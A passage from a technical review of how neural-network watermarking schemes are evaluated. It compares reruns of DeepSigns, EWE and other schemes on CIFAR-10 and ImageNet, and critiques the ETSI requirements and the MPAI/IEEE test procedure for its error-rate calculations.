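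*DeepTracer* compares host networks on ImageNet. Embedding its collage watermark lowered clean accuracy by 1.78 points for ResNet-50, 1.14 for DenseNet-161 and 0.45 for EfficientNet-B2. With 50,000 test images, test-set noise could explain the third loss but not the first two. Watermark accuracy was 100% on the marked networks and 0% on the unmarked ones. The unmarked ResNet-50 reached only 58.75% clean accuracy, about 17 points less than the ResNet-50 of Lukas and colleagues on the same dataset, so a better-trained host might lose more or less accuracy.

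### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

DeepSigns is the clearest example of a scheme that worked on CIFAR-10 but had problems on ImageNet. Its white-box version relies on images of one class producing similar activity in a network's inner layers, so that each class forms a cluster. The owner trains the host network to shift the cluster centres until a secret matrix turns them into the message.

On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues wrote ten bits into each of ten clusters and reproduced the published result. On ImageNet, training became unstable with more than one cluster. The loss term for the message did not converge, and test accuracy kept falling, even after an extensive search for better settings. The scheme's designers had not released any code for them to consult.

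They eventually put all 100 bits into a single cluster and alternated two ordinary training batches with one embedding batch. This worked, but they measured the loss of more than three points on a modified scheme, so it doesn't show how large the loss would have been with the original. The black-box version of DeepSigns seems easier to embed. Lee and colleagues got a watermark accuracy of 100% with it on all five of their datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

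Image size can also affect validity. Lukas and colleagues could erase the watermark of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet, by smoothing the images submitted to a marked model. Some of their filters were three pixels wide, which is 9% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but just over 1% of the width of an ImageNet image. A service that blurs or rescales its inputs could therefore damage a small trigger more than a large one.

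Results can also be worse on ImageNet. DAWN's watermark survived on CIFAR-10 when a simulated thief trained a new network on the service's answers, but the same attack removed it on ImageNet. The tests on unmarked models showed that measured thresholds also differ between datasets. Lukas and colleagues recommend testing on a small dataset, a dataset with large images and a dataset with many classes, and they use ImageNet for the last two.

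### Public pretrained models as controls

Developers have published many networks trained on ImageNet, and these can serve as unmarked models at almost no cost. Lukas and colleagues took 20 from torchvision, a widely used software library. Training 20 such networks would have cost about $860.

If none of the 20 models gave a false positive, the upper 95% confidence limit on the false positive rate among such models is 14%. But the 20 belong to about nine families, and if models in the same family behave alike, the limit is closer to 28%. The collection usually has only one or two trained versions of each architecture, so evaluators can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the random seed. None of the 20 is a transformer, though a competitor today could well use one.

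All of these networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. This makes them demanding controls for keys that exploit shared mistakes, such as adversarial images, but we can learn little from them about a competitor who collected other data.

For most commercial tasks, no suitable public models exist. For example, the owner of a classifier for machine faults can't test its key on networks that only recognise ImageNet's classes. The owner could fine-tune public networks for the task, which takes much less computation than training new ones. However, networks that start from the same public file share much of what they have learned, so they don't count as independent samples, though they are realistic controls if competitors also start from that file.

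Marks in the weights are also hard to check across architectures, because the secret matrix fits only a layer of a specific shape, which most other designs lack. Testing a white-box scheme therefore requires unmarked models with the host's architecture, which evaluators usually have to train themselves.

### Shared toolboxes and what reruns found

Lukas and colleagues released their code as the Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox and published their full results alongside it. The toolbox contains the eleven schemes they tested and a large set of removal attacks, with the settings for each, so anyone can test a new scheme under the same conditions. It mainly measures resistance to removal, and the experiments published with it use only convolutional hosts. Ngo and colleagues based their 2025 version of EWE on the toolbox.

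Lee and colleagues released a second collection, wm-eval-zoo. They rewrote nine of its 11 schemes in one software framework and ran the other two, EWE and Passport, in their original code. Of the 55 marked models, 45 reached a watermark accuracy of at least 99%. Passport reached 100% on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet but only 84% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues suspect that the abstract trigger images they chose caused the lower scores.

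EWE had the three lowest results. It matched every trigger label on MNIST, but only 62.8% on CIFAR-100 and 15.5% on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues consider these results too low for an ownership claim and say they agree with the results EWE's designers reported. However, Ngo and colleagues got 100% with EWE on CIFAR-10, also using a ResNet-18 host.

The two reruns also disagree about clean accuracy. The marked network of Lee and colleagues scored 3.08 points higher than their unmarked one, while the marked networks of Ngo and colleagues scored nearly six points lower. A host that has hardly learned the watermark should lose less accuracy, which may explain part of the gap. The three-point gain must have another cause, probably a difference in training between the marked and unmarked networks. To make a result reproducible, evaluators evidently need to publish the trigger images, the share of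 each batch filled with triggers and the training settings of both networks, as well as the scheme, dataset and host.

### Foundation models as hosts

Recent work has moved from finished classifiers to the pretrained networks that others build them on. *ArmSSL* (2026), for example, proposes a black-box watermark for networks pretrained without labels. These host networks have no fixed classes, so a trigger set of images and labels may be useless once a customer has added new classes, and the chance level of 1/C no longer applies.

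Chistyakova and Pautov therefore read their message from the host's numerical output. They also tested an older classifier watermark, based on randomised smoothing, on the foundation model CLIP. After five passes of fine-tuning for segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions), none of the older watermark remained, while 97% of their own could still be read.

For DINOv2, the other foundation model they marked, they report the share of 1,000 images on which verification detects the message. It was 100% for pruned copies, 87% for a copy fine-tuned for classification and 75% for one fine-tuned for segmentation. They had calculated a one-in-a-million probability that a real copy would fall below 75%, so a result right at that boundary suggests that the calculation is too optimistic for heavier fine-tuning.

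In the same comparison, the message was not detected on any image for two independent models, CLIP and a variant of DINOv2. With no false positives in two models, the upper 95% limit on the false-positive rate is 78%. The 1,000 independent models used for the calculated rate include fine-tuned, pruned and distilled versions of existing networks. Few organisations train foundation models from scratch, so many of the 1,000 probably derive from the same few originals.

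## What surveys and written standards ask evaluators to report

Many papers that propose a watermark, including those behind all eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested, never explain how to set its decision threshold. This makes published results hard to check, because without knowing how many matches are enough, nobody can tell whether a damaged copy still carries the watermark.

Their checklist for future papers includes the threshold, every adjustable setting of the scheme, accuracy on each class, and embedding time relative to training time. How an author should derive the threshold depends on the key. Lukas and colleagues note that an author can calculate it for the random labels of Adi and colleagues, but needs to test unmarked models to derive it for BlackMarks.

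Boenisch explains that such tests are never complete because the false-positive rate depends on how potentially every unmarked model responds to the key, including models the evaluator doesn't know about. Random labels avoid this problem for the average over keys, since the calculation holds for any independent model. For other keys, evaluators can only test a sample of models, so they should describe the sample well enough for readers to judge whether a competitor's model would resemble those tested.

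### ETSI's seven requirements

Technical report TR 104 032 from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2024) lists seven "preliminary" requirements for watermarks. Three match the measurements discussed here: the watermark should not significantly reduce accuracy (fidelity), and verification should rarely miss a marked model (reliability) or flag an unmarked one (integrity). The other four are resistance to removal, a clear link to the owner, capacity and low computational overhead.

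None of the seven has a numerical limit. ETSI asks for "minimal" false negatives and "minimal" false alarms, as Boenisch did earlier, but changing the threshold to reduce one usually increases the other. The word "significantly" is equally imprecise. ETSI mentions that entangled watermarks can reduce accuracy by up to 20% but does not say whether this is too much.

ETSI defines capacity as the number of times an owner can verify the model, whereas most authors mean the length of the message. Each verification may reveal the triggers, so the owner needs several keys in the same model. ETSI warns that a large number of watermarks will reduce accuracy. An owner who embeds five keys should therefore measure the loss of accuracy with all five in place.

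ETSI also expects watermarking to remain an informal way of detecting misuse, because a formal system for registering and verifying watermarks may be very costly. An owner who only wants to know which models to investigate can tolerate more false positives than one who plans to accuse someone publicly.

### The MPAI specifications and their adoption by IEEE

The non-profit Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence (MPAI) has written a test procedure. MPAI (2026) dates its first specification, which covers only watermarks, to January 2023. It describes how to measure whether a watermark harms the network's performance, whether a detector finds the watermark, and how much computing it takes to insert and detect it. The engineering association IEEE approved this text as IEEE 3304-2023 in November 2023, and the standard is still active.

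MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* extends the procedure to fingerprints. Version 1.0 appeared in November 2024. IEEE (2026) adopted version 1 as IEEE 3309-2026, which it approved in March 2026 and published in June, and which is also active. MPAI had already produced version 1.1 in 2025, so testers should state which version they followed. The details below come from version 1.1. MPAI says this version keeps the methods of the 2023 specification, so the same problems probably affect both IEEE standards.

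In May 2026, MPAI approved another specification, NNW-TEC, which applies the procedure to three schemes, and decided to submit it to IEEE as well.

### How MPAI counts detection errors

MPAI gives the tester the following steps:

1. Choose M unmarked networks trained on the same dataset, and D messages of equal length, called payloads.
2. Embed each payload in a separate copy of each network. This gives M × D marked networks.
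3. Apply one modification at one strength, such as pruning 20% of the weights, to all M × (D + 1) networks, marked and unmarked.
4. Run the detector on every network and count the false positives and false negatives.
5. Read a payload from every network and calculate the symbol error rate, which is the share of symbols that differ from the original payload. If the symbols are bits, this is the bit error rate.
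6. Repeat with other strengths and other modifications.

With ten networks and nine payloads, the tester examines 100 networks, ten unmarked and 90 marked. MPAI lists seven kinds of modification and gives a range for each. For example, pruning can remove up to 90% of the weights in every layer, and further training can last up to half as long as the original training.

This design usefully modifies the unmarked networks as well as the marked ones. Few published experiments do this, although compression or further training could also change how an unmarked network responds to the triggers. Embedding every payload in every host helps the tester tell a difficult host from a difficult payload. One modification adds two to four further watermarks with random payloads. Applying it to the unmarked networks shows whether the detector misidentifies someone else's watermark as the owner's.

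The steps do not include verifying the watermark on an unmodified network. The mildest quantization setting, which reduces the weights to 32 bits, is nearly the same as no modification because networks commonly use 32-bit weights already. But a tester who skips that setting could publish a full set of results without verifying an intact marked network.

### The wrong denominator

MPAI divides both error counts by M × (D + 1), the total number of networks, but only the M unmarked networks can produce a false positive. With ten unmarked networks and nine payloads, a detector that fires on every unmarked network produces ten false positives among 100 networks. The tester would report a false-positive rate of 10%, when the actual rate is 100%. With 99 payloads, the reported rate for the same detector would be 1%.

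The correction is not part of the specification, but it follows directly from the definitions:

false-positive rate = false positives / M

false-negative rate = false negatives / (M × D)

The next table compares the two calculations for ten networks and nine payloads.

| Detector | False positives | False negatives | False-positive rate, MPAI | False-positive rate, corrected | False-negative rate, MPAI | False-negative rate, corrected |
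|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 10 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers no | 0 | 90 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong on a tenth of each group | 1 | 9 | 1% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The false-negative rate is only slightly too low because most of the networks are marked, but the false-positive rate is too low by a factor of D + 1.

The two MPAI ratios add up to the share of wrong decisions among all the networks tested. But 90% of the networks in this example carry the watermark, whereas most of the models an owner scans will be unrelated to the host.

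A reader can correct published ratios if the tester gives both M and D. MPAI asks only for the product M × D, which is not enough. Ninety marked networks could come from ten hosts with nine payloads each or from 30 hosts with three each. The reader would have to multiply the reported false-positive rate by ten in the first case and by four in the second.

It is also unclear which payload the detector should look for in an unmarked network. The tester could try all of them, which requires no further training and gives M × D negative tests as the denominator for the false-positive rate. But these tests involve only M networks, so if ten networks produce no false positives, the upper 95% limit is still 26%.

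The average symbol error rate has a similar flaw. MPAI averages it over all the networks, but an unmarked network has no original payload to compare with. If the tester compares the decoded bits with a random string, about half will be wrong. A perfect decoder, with no errors on the 90 marked networks and 50% on the ten unmarked ones, would then have an average error rate of 5%, or 25% with one payload per host. The tester should average over the marked networks only and report the rate for unmarked networks separately, where the desired result is around 50%.

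### How MPAI measures the effect on accuracy

For watermarks added to a finished network, the tester measures the performance of the M unmarked networks and the M × D marked ones on the same test data and publishes both sets of results. This is a good design because readers can compare each marked network with its unmarked original, or host, and calculate the embedding loss for each host. The nine marked versions of a host are not independent, so an estimate of uncertainty should start from each host's average loss.

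Some networks, such as foundation models, have no output that can be scored. MPAI tells the tester to connect such a network to others so that the combination performs a recognisable task. For instance, the tester could attach a classifier, and would have to treat the marked and unmarked networks alike.

In this part, MPAI requires datasets with at least ten times as many entries as the network has trainable weights, a rule that is impossible to follow in practice. If an entry is an image, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would be enough for a network with at most 5,000 weights. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights and would need some 260 million images, around 200 times as many as ImageNet provides for training. In NNW-TEC, MPAI itself used CIFAR-10 with VGG16, which has millions of weights.

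For watermarks added during training, the instructions consist of one sentence, which requires the tester to evaluate the marked network as an ordinary network. This measures its accuracy but not the accuracy lost by embedding the watermark, because there is no unmarked network to compare it with. The gap is serious because owners often train a trigger set into the network from the start. To measure the loss, the tester also needs unmarked networks trained in the same way without the triggers.

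In NNW-TEC, MPAI does compare marked and unmarked networks, using a measure called impact:

impact = |P_unmarked − P_marked| / P_unmarked × 100,

where P is the performance. MPAI names accuracy as the performance measure in one place and classification error in another, and the choice matters a great deal. When the digit classifier in the running example falls from 98.0% to 97.6% accuracy, its impact is 0.4% by accuracy but 20% by error, because the errors rise from 2.0% to 2.4%. The published figures must refer to errors. One of them is 175%, and accuracy would have had to nearly triple to produce it. The summary gives 192% for the same network and settings.

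The formula also takes the absolute value of the change, so it doesn't show whether errors rose or fell. An impact of 7% can mean that errors rose from 10% to 10.7% or fell to 9.3%.

MPAI's summary gives an impact of 7% for a trigger-set watermark like that of Adi and colleagues, for both VGG16 and the much smaller ResNet8. Other settings of the same scheme gave between 11% and 28%, with no clear trend. If the unmarked networks had an error rate of about 10%, noise alone in a test set of 10,000 images could produce an impact of up to about 8%. Plain accuracies for both networks would be more informative.

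### The assumption that keys do not matter

MPAI assumes that a method's performance "does not depend on specific Secret Keys", so the tester can vary the payload and keep the key fixed.

The assumption suits schemes that use a random matrix to write a random message into the weights. Lukas and colleagues measured the threshold for the scheme of Uchida and colleagues with 100 keys, and it almost exactly matched the calculated one. The assumption suits random-label trigger sets less well, because an individual key can do much worse than the average over keys.

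The assumption is wrong for adversarial images, entangled watermarks and stamps with a shared label. A stamp that makes a network label cats as dogs may have a quite different false-positive rate from one that makes it label cats as trucks, because unmarked networks confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. Such schemes also often carry no message, so there is no payload to vary and D has no clear meaning.

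The tester could address both problems by drawing D keys instead of D payloads, embedding each key in a copy of every host, and trying each key on every unmarked network. This requires no more marked networks than before, and separate results for each key would show whether the assumption holds.

The assumption also excludes dishonest claimants, who choose a key because other people's models respond to it. So a low error rate in the MPAI test is not evidence that a scheme resists false claims.

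### Decisions left to the tester

Neither ETSI nor MPAI sets a maximum acceptable accuracy loss or false-positive rate. This is reasonable for a general procedure, because the right limits depend on the application, but it means that a watermark cannot pass or fail the MPAI test. If a company advertised a watermark as "tested to IEEE 3304", customers would know how the company made the measurements but not what the results were.

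MPAI also sets no minimum for M, so a tester could use a single host. It requires 95% confidence limits for computing time and memory but not for the error rates, even though a small sample does far more harm there.

The threshold for accepting a watermark is part of the scheme under test, and MPAI does not ask the scheme's developer to justify it. In its own NNW-TEC results, MPAI accepts a trigger-set watermark if more than 40% of the labels match, without giving a reason. With 100 random labels and ten classes, the probability that an unmarked model would exceed 40% is below 10⁻¹⁵, and with only ten labels it is about 0.16%. The threshold is therefore safe against false positives when the trigger labels are random, but not when all the triggers share one label.

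Another scheme in NNW-TEC overwrites a secret selection of weights and later checks whether the current values correlate with the inserted ones. MPAI uses a 5% significance level, so about one unmarked network in 20 should pass by chance. In one experiment it gives the matching correlation threshold as 0.018, but for the 512 weights prescribed in that part of the document, the threshold should be about 0.07. With 512 weights, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.018 about a third of the time. A threshold of 0.018 would fit a selection of roughly 8,000 weights or more, so the experiment may have used a longer mark than the one prescribed.

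For the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, MPAI states that the decoder recovered the message without errors in every configuration. But its table shows that at the lowest embedding strength, 14% of the bits were wrong for VGG16 and 25% for ResNet8. Whether such a network still passes depends on the message length and on a threshold that MPAI does not give. NNW-TEC also contains no false-positive rates, although the procedure it applies requires them.

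MPAI also lets testers choose the unmarked networks, requiring only that they be trained on the training dataset. These same networks later receive the watermark, which makes them ideal baselines for accuracy. They are poor substitutes for a competitor's model, however, because it may have a different architecture, different data and its own watermark. To measure how often an owner would accuse an honest competitor, a tester has to add networks of that kind and report their results separately.
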